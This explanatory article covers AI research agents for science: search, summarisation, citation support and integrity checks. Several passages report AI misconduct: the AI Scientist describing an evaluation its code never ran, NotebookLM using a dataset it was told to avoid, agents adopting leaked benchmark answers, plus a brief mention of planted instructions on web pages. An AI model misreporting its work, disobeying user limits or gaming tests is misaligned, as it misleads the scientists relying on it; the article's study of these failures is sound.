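# AI research agents for science: searching the web, revising on review, and verifying the results

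## What a research agent does and what it means to verify its output

A research agent is a language model that pursues a research question over many steps by calling tools such as search, page reading and code execution. Scientists use these agents to survey literature, analyse data and, lately, write whole papers. The output tends to have citations, numbers and the tone of a journal article, but a language model can produce all of these without any source or analysis to support them, so they are poor evidence that the output is correct. Verifying the output means finding out what supports each claim, where a claim is one statement that a reader can check by itself.

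Checking a research agent's report is slow. *From Fluent to Verifiable* (Rasheed, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) argues that as agents make reports easy to produce, the main effort shifts to working out which passage supports which sentence, what the agent ignored, and where the evidence conflicts.

### The agent loop

A language model takes in text and produces text one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. Without tools, it has only what it learned in training, and it can write a reference to a paper that never existed as fluently as a reference to a real one. Tools let it look things up. A developer tells the model which tools it has, what each does and what form a request must take. When the model writes a request, known as a tool call, ordinary software outside the model carries it out.

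*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the loop used by Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Research agents use the same loop. The software combines the instructions, the list of tools and the user's request into one long text, the prompt, and sends it to the model. The model returns either a tool call or a final message. After each tool call, the software runs the tool, adds the output to the prompt and sends the whole prompt back, so the model can use the result in choosing its next step. Anthropic defines agents as language models "autonomously using tools in a loop", a definition Simon Willison quoted on his weblog in 2025.

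The loop ends when the model produces a message without a tool call, and nothing in the loop checks whether that message is accurate. If the model writes that it has added the file the user wanted, the software stops whether or not the file exists.

Memory is also a weak point. Every model has a context window, the maximum number of tokens it can handle in one call, and an agent that makes hundreds of tool calls can fill it. Codex then compacts the conversation by replacing the history with a shorter version. This can lose details, including conditions the user set at the start. Some systems reduce the load on any one context window by dividing the work. In Anthropic's Research feature, a lead agent plans the project and starts several others, which search in parallel, each with its own context window, and return condensed findings.

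The loop leaves a log of calls and results, but this log gives only part of a claim's provenance, the record of which source, run or file it came from. Rasheed and colleagues point out that a developer can see in the log which papers the agent retrieved and which code it ran, but not which of them supports a given sentence.

### One question, from search to revision

Take an invented question: does coating tomato seeds with a certain soil bacterium help the seedlings grow in salty soil?

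The agent first plans its work by splitting the question into smaller ones, such as which strains people have tried, at what salt levels, and whether anyone found no effect. It searches for each and gets back titles and snippets. It opens the promising results, finds in the second paper that specialists use the term "rhizobacteria", and searches again with that term.

The agent then summarises what it has read in notes. For a 2021 paper by Marek, it writes "greenhouse trial, dry weight up 30 percent", and it may never open the paper again. It drafts the report from these notes, so anything they leave out is also missing from the draft.

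The draft goes to a reviewer agent, a model that criticises the text and returns comments or a score for the next revision. Suppose the reviewer comments that the draft gives the 30 percent figure without its conditions. The agent can go back to Marek's paper and find them, or it can change "raises" to "may raise". Either revision might pass review, but only the first adds evidence.

Rasheed and colleagues divide the work of most such systems into planning, execution, synthesis and review. They note that the reviewer often has the same material as the writer, so it catches contradictions within the text but misses mistakes made in earlier stages. In their survey *Agent Systems for Academic Research Automation*, Beneventano, Neumarker and colleagues (2026) say that a better reviewing model would not by itself remove this limit. Whether a source supports a sentence, or an experiment ran correctly,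 depends on something outside the text. A reviewer that opens the sources or reruns the code can check both.

### Literature reports and research papers

So far the tomato agent has written a literature report. All of its evidence is in other people's documents, which a sceptical reader can open. If we then give the agent the raw data from twelve published trials and it pools them with its own code, the result is a research paper. Part of that paper's evidence consists of the agent's own files, including the code, the data and the log of each run. A reader who has only the finished PDF cannot check that part.

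This is why *Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for paper-writing agents, requires an agent to submit the code it wrote and the execution logs along with its new paper. The agent is given a scientist's earlier paper, with its code and data, and a direction the scientist has proposed for a follow-up study.

*Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes how one such agent, the AI Scientist, gets from an idea to a paper. It works on machine learning, where experiments usually run entirely on a computer. The system builds an archive of research ideas, searches the web and Semantic Scholar, a search service for scholarly papers, and discards ideas that are too similar to existing work. It runs the experiments and takes notes on each in the style of a lab journal. It then uses the notes and plots to fill in a blank conference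 template, section by section. To add citations, it queries Semantic Scholar across 20 rounds and writes a justification for each paper it might cite. An automated reviewer then scores the result. The finished paper contains a literature report as well as experimental results, so a reader has to check both.

Beneventano and colleagues make the same distinction in terms of system design. They argue that retrieving sources and checking that they support a claim can be enough for claims based on the literature, but is too weak for a claim that a method performs well. A performance claim needs code that someone can rerun and numbers that can be traced to a run. Verification can go further in mathematics, where a program called a proof assistant checks every step of a formal proof, but in much laboratory and clinical work the only real check is slow and happens outside the system. In their view,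 the worst errors arise when a manuscript makes claims stronger than the system's best check can support.

### Four questions about a claim

A reader can put up to four questions to any claim in these products, and each needs a different check:

- Does the cited paper or page exist? (citation existence)
- Does it back the claim attached to it? (citation support)
- Is the claim true, given the wider literature?
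- Did the agent do the work that the text describes? (an integrity check tests this)

The sentence "The bacterium raises the dry weight of tomato seedlings in salty soil by 30 percent", with a citation to Marek 2021, could have different facts behind it.

If there is no such paper, the citation fails on existence, and a search of a bibliographic database will usually reveal this. Suppose the paper exists, but Marek's 30 percent gain came from seedlings in ordinary soil, the gain in salty soil was 8 percent, and the agent's note left out the distinction. The search will find the paper, but the citation fails on support because the paper doesn't back up the claim, and somebody has to read it to find that out.

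Suppose instead that Marek did measure a 30 percent gain in salty soil, on forty seedlings in one greenhouse, and four much larger trials have since found no gain. The paper exists and supports the claim, but the claim is still probably false. Checking it requires the wider literature, because the later trials are not in Marek's paper. Sometimes the literature has no settled answer.

Finally, suppose the bacterium does work, and the agent bases the same claim on its own analysis. It writes that it pooled twelve trials and got 30 percent. According to the log, seven of the downloads failed and the code pooled only the other five. The claim is true, but the paper misdescribes the work behind it.

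*WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021) was an early paper to address the gap between whether sources support a claim and whether the claim is true. People rated a model's answers using references the model had collected, because checking a claim against a given set of sources is much easier than judging an arbitrary claim without them. It is also easier to write unambiguous instructions for this task, so raters agree more often. But the paper warned that this method rewards a model for cherry-picking references that raters will find convincing, even when those references give an unfair picture of the evidence, so a model could pass every support check and still mislead.

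Menick, Trebacz and colleagues (2022), in *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes*, told their raters to mark an answer as supported only if the quoted evidence was enough to convince them that the whole answer was true. A rater who knew that the answer was false had to mark it unsupported. Even with that strict rule, Menick and colleagues concluded that "not all claims supported by evidence are true."

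An agent can also produce a correct result but cite sources that don't support it. Rasheed and colleagues describe ChemCrow, a chemistry agent that planned correct syntheses but credited the reaction conditions to papers that had used different catalysts or starting materials.

Lee and colleagues define integrity by the failures that make a submission untrustworthy regardless of what it reports, such as describing work the agent never did or giving numbers that contradict the logs. These failures have little to do with citations. *Beyond fabrication* (2026), a study of the same benchmark, states the test as whether the reported values trace to recorded outputs and whether the described method matches the code. Rasheed and colleagues describe a failure of this sort in the AI Scientist. Its plan called for cross-validation, which tests a model on held-out slices of the data, with several values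 of one setting. Later revisions of the code in effect tested only one value, but the paper still described the broader evaluation. Because the code ran normally, a check for errors would have missed the mismatch.

### History: from browsing models to deep research

Later models have overtaken the systems described in this part. Nakano and colleagues at OpenAI published WebGPT in December 2021. They gave the language model GPT-3 a text-only browser in which it could search Bing, follow links, find phrases on a page, scroll, quote passages and end the session. The system saved each quote as a reference with the page's title and domain, and after browsing, the model wrote its answer from the question and these references. In 56 percent of comparisons, human raters preferred the best version's answers to those written by people using the same browser.

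GopherCite, which Menick and colleagues built at DeepMind in March 2022, passed the user's question to Google Search unchanged and produced an answer with a quote from a source. A constraint on the output forced the quote to match the source word for word. This guarantees that the quoted words are in the document, but not that they support the answer.

Both systems answered single questions from existing documents. In 2024 the Tokyo company Sakana AI introduced the first AI Scientist, which ran its own experiments. *The Agentic Scientist* (Lange, Grillotti and colleagues, 2026) compares the versions. The first relied on human-written code templates for each topic, while the second, in 2025, needed no templates and explored many variants of an experiment in a branching search. That year the team submitted three papers to a workshop at a leading machine learning conference, with the organisers'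 consent. One scored above the average threshold for acceptance, and the team withdrew it as planned. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that this result is limited, because people had picked the three papers from a larger batch and the workshop accepted 70 percent of submissions.

Meanwhile the literature report became a commercial product. Citron (2024), in *Try Deep Research and our new experimental model in Gemini*, announced Google's version that December. It proposed a plan for the user to revise or approve, searched and read in turns for a few minutes, and returned a report with links. OpenAI followed in February 2025 with deep research, which worked for 5 to 30 minutes and drew on hundreds of sources. OpenAI's *Introducing deep research* (2025) acknowledges that the product sometimes made up facts, could fail to tell authoritative information from rumour, and often conveyed uncertainty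 badly. The same announcement promises a "well-documented, verified answer" because each claim has a citation. A citation makes a claim easier to verify, but someone still has to check it.

### Systems in use in late 2026

Scientists now use AI routinely. In *AI in Science*, Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026) surveyed more than 600 scientists. Nearly half used some form of AI every day, and the survey found substantial demand for verification of its output. Anthropic's *How scientists use Claude* (2026) draws on 207,000 research sessions with the company's model. In *Science at the Frontier*, Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026) studied the ChatGPT messages of 1,819 academic scientists. Reading and writing accounted for over half of the average scientist's scientific messages. After about a third of requests, the scientists came back to have the output clarified, checked or revised. Scientists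 can also check a result without telling ChatGPT, so they did not necessarily take the rest on trust.

*Autonomous scientific discovery* (Guo, Di and colleagues, 2026) describes systems ranging from assistants for single tasks to increasingly autonomous machine scientists. Deep research products are among the less autonomous. They still write literature reports, but they now give people more control. Since February 2026, OpenAI's version has let users restrict the search to sites they trust and interrupt a run to redirect it. Other scientists use general agent platforms with scientific tools attached. *No. 032* (Torres, 2026), an issue of a newsletter on AI in science, lists several from autumn 2026, including Google's Antigravity, which has a plugin for more than 30 life-science databases.

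"Co-scientists" do more of the thinking and leave the laboratory work to people. *AI参与科研方式发生深刻变化* (张, 2026), a report in China's Science and Technology Daily, describes two that appeared in *Nature* in May 2026: Google DeepMind's Co-Scientist and Robin, from the start-up FutureHouse. Both propose hypotheses, design experiments to test them, interpret the data and change direction in response. Biomni, from the start-up Phylo, planned a gene-editing experiment from the inserted sequence to the final check that the edit had worked, but did none of the bench work. LabOS monitors bench work through smart glasses and raises an alert when an experiment departs from the plan. Kosmos, which analyses large datasets, is also in use.

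Roberts, Abrams and colleagues (2026), in *An open agentic AI co-scientist for clinical and biomedical discovery*, present OpenScientist, an open-source system that combines literature research with data analysis. In one of their five case studies, it built a model to predict survival from proteins in the blood. The model predicted survival in a group of patients whose data the researchers had withheld, which is a more direct check than most claims from an agent get.

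The most autonomous research agents write papers. Lange and colleagues built the AI Scientist's successor, the Agentic Scientist, out of coding agents that test hypotheses in parallel. Its writer agent must supply a map from claims to sources along with the manuscript, and a separate audit agent, working on a read-only copy of the files, flags numbers and conclusions that contradict the data. Google's ScientistTwo undergoes a comparable audit, in which Nam, Yoon and colleagues (*ScientistTwo*) rerun the code to confirm each reported number, look for violations of the task's rules, confirm that every citation exists and compare the written method with the implementation line by line. They call the results "fully verified and reproducible", but the checks they list don't include whether a cited paper supports the sentence that cites it.

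## Searching the web and the scholarly literature

Everything an agent writes about the literature depends on what its search found. If the tomato agent finds Marek's trial but misses the four larger ones that found no gain, a reader can't tell from the report that those trials are missing.

Recall and precision measure how well a search went. If G is the set of relevant sources and R is the set the agent returned, recall is |R ∩ G| / |G|, the share of relevant sources that the agent found, and precision is |R ∩ G| / |R|, the share of returned sources that are relevant. If 100 trials bear on the tomato question and the agent returns 50 papers, 40 of them relevant, its recall is 40 percent and its precision is 80 percent. Anyone can estimate precision by looking through the 50 papers, but recall is much harder to estimate because it depends on how many relevant papers the agent missed.

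### The search loop

The agent starts by splitting the question into parts, as in the tomato example. It needs a separate query for trials that found no effect, because a search for "bacteria improve tomato growth in salty soil" will mostly return papers reporting an improvement. DeepTRACE, an audit of deep research products, found one-sided reports, and searches like this may be one cause.

The agent then writes its queries, and the best wording depends on how the search tool matches text. BM25, a standard form of keyword search, scores a document by how often the query's words occur in it, giving rare words more weight. It is good at finding a strain by its code name, but a query for "soil bacterium" can miss a paper that only uses the word "rhizobacteria". Meaning-based search uses a model to turn the query and each document into lists of numbers, called embeddings, and returns the documents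 whose embeddings are closest to the query's. It would probably find the rhizobacteria paper but can confuse two strains with similar descriptions.

Many systems use both. Chaganti (2026), in *On-Device Deep Research at 4B*, merged the two lists of results with a method called reciprocal rank fusion. Each document gets a score for its position in each list, and the method adds the scores, so documents near the top of both lists come first. This was not enough to find everything. Chaganti gave a small model 63 questions and a closed collection of 1,062 documents, which contained every paper the agent was supposed to cite. The search returned fewer than half of those papers. To see where papers get lost, Chaganti uses a simple identity:

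citation recall = retrieval recall × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of relevant papers found by the search that the agent cites. The agent cited most of these papers, but its citation recall stayed near 40 percent because the search missed the other relevant ones.

Another choice is where to search. The open web includes trial registries, government reports and preprints, but also much unreliable material. A scholarly index such as Semantic Scholar or OpenAlex covers less but stores authors, dates and reference lists in a form that software can use. Indexes also differ in how much of each paper they search. *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (Al Kalbani, Schultz and colleagues, 2026) reports the number of results for "Spanish plume", the name of a weather pattern linked to severe storms in western Europe. Web of Science, which searches only titles, abstracts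 and keywords, returned 11 results, while Google Scholar, which searches full text, returned 183.

The AI Scientist uses Semantic Scholar at two points. Before running an experiment, it checks whether the idea is new. Lu and colleagues allow up to ten rounds of queries for this check, and in each round the system can refine its search based on what it has found. It searches again when adding citations, using the 20 rounds described earlier. Missing a paper at this stage makes the related-work section slightly worse, but missing one in the novelty check does more damage if that paper already contains the idea, because the system will then present old work as new.

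A search tool returns a ranked list of links with short snippets, and the agent has to choose which to open. An agent can scan hundreds of snippets, but they often leave out conditions that matter, such as the salt level in a trial. Opening the full text uses more of the context window, and how much of each source the model reads also affects how well its citations support its claims.

Some evidence appears only in a paper's figures or tables. *Introducing PaperQA3* (White, Braza and colleagues, 2026) describes the algorithm behind Edison Scientific's literature agent, which reads text, figures and tables from over 150 million papers and patents. Showing the model every figure from every candidate paper can confuse it, because some are unrelated to the question. Searching for figures by their embeddings is also difficult, because many have vague captions. PaperQA3 lets the model decide when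 to look at a figure and when it has enough evidence to answer. In one example, a user asked how much accuracy AlphaFold2, a program that predicts protein structures, lost when its developers removed one component. The AlphaFold2 paper shows the answer, a modest drop, only in a figure. The agent found the paper, picked out the right figure and zoomed in to estimate the drop.

The papers an agent has already found are also a good way to find more, because they have reference lists. Sahu, Charlin and Pal (2026), in *Rethinking Literature Search Evaluation*, measured how much this helps. They took 250 computer science papers and tested whether a system could recover the papers that each one cites. Keyword queries to scholarly indexes recovered fewer than 20 percent. When the system also followed the reference lists of the papers it found, recall rose above 80 percent, but only with about 10,000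 candidates for each paper. Nobody will read 10,000 papers, so the system has to rank them. With the most precise ranking method, which used embeddings, the results depended heavily on how far down the list a reader was willing to go:

| Candidates kept | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 16.8% | 9.6% |
| 100 | 8.0% | 22.2% |
| 1,000 | 1.9% | 51.9% |

Someone who read the top 100 would find about 8 of the cited papers and miss more than three quarters. The task was also easier than an ordinary search in one respect, because the system had the full text of a finished paper, whereas an agent usually starts with only a question.

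After some reading, the agent notes what information it still lacks and searches again. If it finds nothing on some point, either the research doesn't exist or the queries were wrong. *PARIS* (2026) describes a team of agents that carries out systematic reviews, which try to find every study on a question by a stated procedure. Because of the queries used in one run, none of the included papers dealt with removing duplicate records, although tools for this exist. Before an agent reports a gap in the literature, it should at least try rewording its queries.

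A developer can also divide the search among several agents, as Anthropic's Research feature does. This saves time and seems to raise scores. R&D World (2026) compiled results on BrowseComp, a test of web browsing, in which Claude Mythos 5 scored 88.0 percent as a single agent and 93.3 percent as a team, while Claude Opus 4.8 went from 84.3 to 88.5 percent. A team can read more pages than a single agent, so the gain may come partly from the extra searching. If the agents all use the same index, they will all miss any pages that aren't in it.

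Finally, the agent has to stop searching. A fixed budget, like the AI Scientist's ten rounds, keeps the cost predictable but may end the search too early. A stopping rule adapts to the question. For example, the agent might stop after five queries in a row that find no new relevant papers, though this fails if the queries are nearly identical. PaperQA3 leaves the decision to the model, which is flexible but makes it harder for a reader to know why the search ended.

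Limits can also take effect without anyone noticing. In one *PARIS* run, the agent that planned the search had a rule to go through every page of results, but the run's template set a target of about 200 papers. The first round therefore took only the first page for each query. The agents logged the total number of results, so a person could spot the problem by comparing that total with the number of papers collected.

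### Training and testing search ability

Nakano and colleagues first trained WebGPT to imitate people using its browser. Developers of newer agents also use reinforcement learning. The model uses search to try to answer many questions with known answers, and training makes the choices that led to right answers more likely.

*Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) includes a rare comparison of a research agent, Tongyi Deep Research, with the model its developers started from, Qwen3-30B-A3B. On MedXpertQA, a set of difficult medical questions, the base model scored 21.8 percent. The trained agent scored 28.5 percent without web search and 40.6 percent with it. Training therefore helped even without search, and web access added a larger gain. The comparison doesn't include the base model with web search, so it's unclear how much of the second gain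 came from learning to search well.

The usual test of browsing is BrowseComp, which OpenAI released in 2025. Its 1,266 questions have short answers that are hard to find but easy to check. A question of this type might give a few facts about the authors of an obscure paper and ask for its title. The best scores are now around 90 percent. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the September 2026 announcement of that model, lists these:

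| Model | BrowseComp score |
|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 91.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 90.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 90.4% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 87.4% |

These scores depend on both the model and its search tools. OpenRouter (2026), a company that gives developers access to many models, tested four models with four search providers, allowing 1, 5 or 25 turns of searching. The best result in August was 89.0 percent, from Claude Opus 5 using Perplexity's search with 25 turns.

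A high score on BrowseComp doesn't mean that an agent can find all the literature on a topic. Each BrowseComp question has one answer, so the agent can stop once it finds a page that fits all the clues, but a literature review has no such clear stopping point. Al Kalbani and colleagues tested some of the same models on a literature search. They asked five tools to find every peer-reviewed article that mentions the Spanish plume, and compared the results with a list of 102 articles that people had assembled for a published review. Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol found 42 of the listed articles, and Claude Code with Claude Opus 5 found 15.

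Another weakness of browsing tests is that the answers may be online. Wang and colleagues call this search-time contamination and distinguish three degrees of it. In the first, the search returns links to the test itself, such as its page on a data-hosting site. In the second, the agent opens a page containing the question or the article it was based on. In the third, the agent opens a page with both the question and the answer. On MedMCQA, an older medical test, the agent could find the answers to nearly a quarter of the questions. Gemini Deep Research visited pages with both question and answer for 60 of 100 sampled questions from another test, MedQA.

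When an agent finds a leaked answer, the search log shows it visiting an exam-preparation site or a dataset page, then dropping its own line of reasoning and adopting the answer it found. Once Tongyi Deep Research had found a leaked answer, it was right more than 95 percent of the time on most of the tests. The effect on overall scores was smaller, at most 4 percent, partly because the agent could already answer many of the leaked questions. Anthropic (2026) lowered Claude Opus 4.6's BrowseComp score from 86.81 to 86.57 percent after an improved detector flagged 11 answers that a team of agents had reached by unintended routes.

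An agent may use the answers even when told not to. Al Kalbani and colleagues also asked NotebookLM, Google's tool for questions about uploaded documents, to search for the Spanish plume articles. They told it not to use the public dataset that contains the list of 102, but it did, so they didn't score its search. Wang and colleagues recommend running agents in a closed environment without access to the test materials, keeping test questions private, and publishing the full search log so that others can look for leaks.

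### How much agents miss

Together, the five tools in the Spanish plume test found 57 of the 102 articles. Of the three tools other than Codex and Claude Code, ChatGPT Deep Research found 40, Gemini Deep Research 16 and Claude's web interface 7. Every tool missed important articles, finding between 4 and 12 of the 18 in which the plume is a substantial part of the argument. Most of the 102 articles only mention the plume in passing, so missing some of those might not matter much.

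Paywalls explain much of why the agents missed articles. Al Kalbani and colleagues ran Codex and Claude Code again with the same prompt after signing in to the University of Manchester's library subscriptions. Codex went from 42 articles to 82, and Claude Code from 15 to 79. Most of the gain came from journals on one publisher's platform, Wiley. The result is encouraging for scientists whose institutions have good subscriptions, though both agents still missed about a fifth of the articles.

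Some barriers are technical rather than financial. Articles in the American Meteorological Society's journals are free to read a year after publication, but the society's website blocked Claude Code's automated requests, and Claude Code found none of the 11 articles on the list before the login. The site did not block Codex, which found 8. Google Scholar interrupted both agents with a test meant to keep out bots. Wiley has many older articles in the journal *Weather* only as scanned images, so a search can't match a phrase inside them.

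A reader can look for signs of these barriers. The tools found 78 percent of the articles published since 2020 but only 48 percent of those from 1995 to 2019, so a reference list made up mostly of recent papers is a warning sign in a field with a long history. The absence of a major journal or publisher is another. The log may record pages that failed to load. A reader can also check that the agent names every article it counts. Gemini reported 35 articles but named only 16, so nobody could check the other 19.

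Other tests have found even lower recall. In *TaxoBench* (2026), seven deep research agents searched for papers that experts had cited on a topic, and the best, OpenAI's o3, found 20.9 percent. Three newer agents found at most 25.1 percent, and they improved mainly by listing more papers, which lowered their precision.

Low scores of this kind need some care, because they are calculated by taking a human reference list as the right answer. Sahu and colleagues had a language model rate how relevant each cited paper was to the citing paper's topic. Only 51 percent of the human citations were rated at least moderately relevant, compared with 86 to 88 percent for lists of the same length from the best automatic rankings. Some of the other human citations were to software or standard methods, which are reasonable to cite but which a topic search isn't meant to find. Human authors were also about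 2.5 times as likely as the best rankings to cite their own work or that of a direct co-author. The model saw only the cited papers' titles and abstracts, and Sahu and colleagues did not compare its ratings with those of human experts, so the 51 percent is a rough figure. Still, an agent loses little by missing one of these less relevant citations. The Spanish plume test largely avoids this problem, because an article either contains the phrase or doesn't.

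### Sources that should not count

A search can also return unreliable papers. If a journal retracts a paper after an agent's copy was made, the copy will still look normal. Checking a database of retractions is the easiest way to catch this. PaperQA3 gathers information about each document from many sources to determine whether the journal has retracted the paper or is predatory, meaning that it publishes almost anything for a fee. White and colleagues pass this information to the model because models tend to treat any source they are given as reliable.

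Machine-written papers are hard to screen out because ordinary bibliographic records don't mark them. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that systems like theirs could add noise to the scientific literature. Machine-written web pages may also repeat one another, so an agent that finds the same figure on six sites may count it as six pieces of evidence when all six sites copied it from one place. A sensible check is to trace the figure back to the study that measured it. Web pages may also contain instructions aimed at the agent, which it can mistake for its user's.

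### Estimating the missed sources

In ordinary use there is no list of 102 articles to compare with, but a method from ecology offers a way to estimate recall. To estimate how many fish live in a lake, biologists catch some, mark and release them, and then count how many fish in a second catch have marks.

The same calculation works for papers. Suppose that two independent searches find 40 and 50 relevant papers, with 25 in common. The second search found 25 of the first search's 40 papers, or 62.5 percent. If it found the same share of all the relevant papers, then its 50 papers are 62.5 percent of the total, and the total is 80. In general, if the searches find n₁ and n₂ papers with m in common, the estimated total is

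N ≈ n₁ × n₂ / m = 40 × 50 / 25 = 80

Together the two searches found 40 + 50 − 25 = 65 different papers. That is about 81 percent of 80, which suggests about 15 are still missing.

The calculation assumes that the searches are independent, so that a paper found by one search is no more likely than any other paper to be found by the second. Real searches rarely satisfy this, because both tend to find famous papers and miss paywalled ones. This makes the overlap larger than it would be by chance, so the estimated total is too small and the estimated recall too high. Suppose there are another 40 relevant papers behind a paywall that neither search can pass. The two lists would be the same, but the true total would be 120, and the 65 papers found would be only 54 percent of it.

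The Spanish plume test shows how large the error can be. Codex found 42 articles and ChatGPT Deep Research found 40. Since all five tools together found only 57, these two lists must have shared at least 25 articles. The formula then gives a total of at most 67, but the true number was 102. By that estimate, the two tools had found at least 85 percent of the literature, when they had found at most 56 percent. Both ran on the same model with the same prompt, and no text search could match a phrase inside a scanned page.

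The estimate can also be too high if the two searches overlap less than independent searches would. This happens when one covers a medical index and the other an engineering index, or when a preprint and its journal version are counted as different papers. But two similar agents are more likely to miss the same papers, so it's safer to treat their estimate as a minimum for the number of relevant papers.

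Screening workflows can all reject a paper that is relevant. *Evaluating human and LLM screening workflows in a conceptually complex scoping review* (2026) reports on 209 records that all four of its original workflows had rejected. A later run with GPT-5.4 kept 13 of them. On a second look, 11 of those were clearly off topic, but the other two should have gone forward for a full reading.

Another way to check a search is to see how many known relevant papers it finds. *Component Replacement in LLM Agents* (2026), a review of research on language-model agents, found 145 of 146 known studies on the preprint server arXiv. But the reviewers had chosen the new search terms using known studies that an earlier search missed, and they say the result is not an independent estimate of recall. A fair test requires setting the known papers aside before writing the queries. The check also covered only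 arXiv, while 65 of the 348 studies in the final review came from Scopus, a subscription index, and another 24 came from supplementary searches, including 11 found by tracking citations.

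## Summarising sources and writing the cited report

After searching, an agent usually has more text than it can write from. In *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents*, Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett (2026) collected the full text of the documents that Claude Sonnet 5 cited in a set of research reports. Each report cited about 22 documents, totalling about 324,000 tokens. At that rate, a report with 300 sources would draw on more than 4 million tokens, so the agent has to write from shortened versions.

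Dividing the work among several agents shortens the source material further, because each agent passes on a summary of what it found. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) describes this process in AI-Q, an open-source system from Nvidia. A planner drafts the outline, researcher agents search and write notes, and a lead agent called the orchestrator writes the report from those notes. The search service also summarises each page before a researcher agent sees it, so a fact from a web page can be rewritten three times before it reaches the reader.

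### Ways to shorten the reading

Some systems split each document into passages of a few paragraphs. A model scores each passage for relevance to the question and summarises the best ones, and the writer sees only those summaries. This suits a narrow question, but a passage can depend on information elsewhere in the paper. The 30 percent gain might appear in Marek's results section, while the fact that those seedlings grew in ordinary soil appears only in the methods section.

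MS-Agent, another open-source system that Hirsch and colleagues studied, sends each web page to a small model, which returns a summary and key excerpts. MS-Agent cuts pages off at 50,000 characters, so the model never receives the end of a very long paper, where authors often discuss limitations.

Notes can also go into a structured record with fixed fields. MS-Agent's "evidence notes" have fields for the finding, contradicting evidence and a list of sources with quality ratings. The field for contradicting evidence prompts the model to look for some. *Artificial intelligence can match domain experts in evidence extraction and critical appraisal*, a study of papers on microbes and cancer, suggests that templates and clearly defined criteria may help to prevent models from inventing evidence. Models extracting evidence from the papers rarely invented anything, though they more often left things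 out.

With an outline, the writer needs fewer notes at a time. MS-Agent writes one chapter at a time, so it needs to load only that chapter's notes. Its orchestrator plans the report before any search, whereas AI-Q's planner searches first. An outline written before any reading is a prediction of what the sources will contain. If the tomato report has a chapter on how the bacterium helps but none on trials that found no gain, the report may leave those trials out. The agent can avoid this by revising the outline as it reads.

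### Kosmos and its shared record

Kosmos, from the company Edison Scientific, relies on a structured record more than most systems do. Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues (2025), in *Kosmos*, call this record a "world model". A scientist gives Kosmos a dataset and a broad objective, and it then works in cycles for up to 12 hours:

1. Kosmos queries the world model and proposes up to ten tasks.
2. Data-analysis agents and literature agents carry out the tasks in parallel.
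3. Kosmos adds a summary of each result to the world model, and the next cycle begins.

When Kosmos judges that it has met the objective, it writes three or four reports. Every statement in them cites either a paper or a Jupyter notebook (a file that holds code and its output).

In an average run, Kosmos starts data-analysis agents 166 times, and they execute 42,000 lines of code. It starts literature agents 36 times, and they read 1,500 papers, or about 40 per task. No single agent could hold all this material, but each one handles only its own task, and Kosmos plans the next cycle from the summaries.

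In one run, Kosmos received measurements of small molecules in mouse brains. Cooling had protected some of these brains from injury, and Kosmos had to find which metabolic changes might explain this. The data-analysis agents found the largest change in nucleotides, the building blocks of DNA and RNA. Levels of nucleotide precursors had fallen and levels of finished nucleotides had risen, as if the brain were recycling old material. A literature agent then found papers describing this recycling as a way to save energy in the cold. Kosmos also tested whether the brain was making nucleotides from scratch, but ruled this out after finding no strong correlation with the necessary ingredients.

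Scientists working from the same data had also concluded that the brain was recycling nucleotides. But the data showed only the amount of each molecule at one moment, and ruling out the production of new ones would require measurements over time. Mitchener and colleagues acknowledge that this part of the conclusion is not definitive. The citation leads to a notebook with a correctly calculated correlation, and a reader needs some biochemistry to see that the correlation doesn't prove recycling. Scientists who checked a sample of statements from Kosmos's reports judged 79.4 percent of them accurate.

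### How findings lose their qualifications

Models often make a finding sound more general when they summarise it. *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original abstracts and articles, and looked for three changes: from a specific group to a whole category (from "patients in the trial" to "patients"), from past to present tense, and from a description to a recommendation. DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and LLaMA 3.3 70B overgeneralised in 26 to 73 percent of cases, depending on the model and the prompt. The Claude models' summaries did not differ significantly from the originals. For a set of medical articles that experts had also summarised, the odds of a broad generalisation were nearly five times as high in the models' summaries as in the experts'.

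These figures include some mild changes. For example, one summary changed a finding that coffee "did not" significantly increase extra heartbeats to say that it "does not". Peters and Chin-Yee checked only whether the original had used the broader wording, not whether the evidence justified it. The newest models they tested date from early 2025.

One possible cause is that models rate general statements as more convincing than people do. In *Generics in science communication* (2026), models gave scientific conclusions and unquantified generalisations higher ratings than laypeople or scientists did.

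One summary that Peters and Chin-Yee collected shows how much information a single handover can remove. The original trial tested dulaglutide, a diabetes drug. In the table below, LLaMA 3.3 70B wrote the summary in the second row, and the last row is an invented example of what a writer might produce from that summary.

| Stage | Wording | What is lost |
|---|---|---|
| Trial's conclusion | Weekly dulaglutide, at 0.75 or 1.5 mg, improved blood-sugar control more than placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes, but had no effect on body mass index | |
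| Researcher's note | Dulaglutide is an effective and safe treatment option for improving blood-sugar control in young people with type 2 diabetes | The doses, the placebo, the 26 weeks and the lack of effect on body mass index |
| Final report | Effective and safe drugs for young people with type 2 diabetes include dulaglutide | What the drug is effective at |

The note also adds the word "safe", which isn't in the trial's conclusion. A doctor looking for a drug that also reduces weight would find no warning in the final report. A reviewer who compared the report with the note would find no mistake, because the writer's sentence follows from the note.

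Spitale and Germani (2026), in *The 42 problem in AI-assisted research*, argue that conditions like these are part of a scientific finding, so a summary without them reports a different finding. How much a summary can leave out depends on its use. The note above is enough for a scientist deciding whether to read the dulaglutide trial, who needs only the direction of the result. The missing conditions become a problem when someone later uses the same note to write a treatment guideline. Spitale and Germani present this as a prediction, since nobody has yet followed a machine-written summary from its first use to its last. But they point out that people were already citing hypotheses repeatedly until they were treated as facts before language models existed.

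In *Large Language Models for Oncology Guideline Maintenance*, GPT and Gemini drafted updates to a guideline on a type of lymphoma, and both often described modest effects as "practice-changing".

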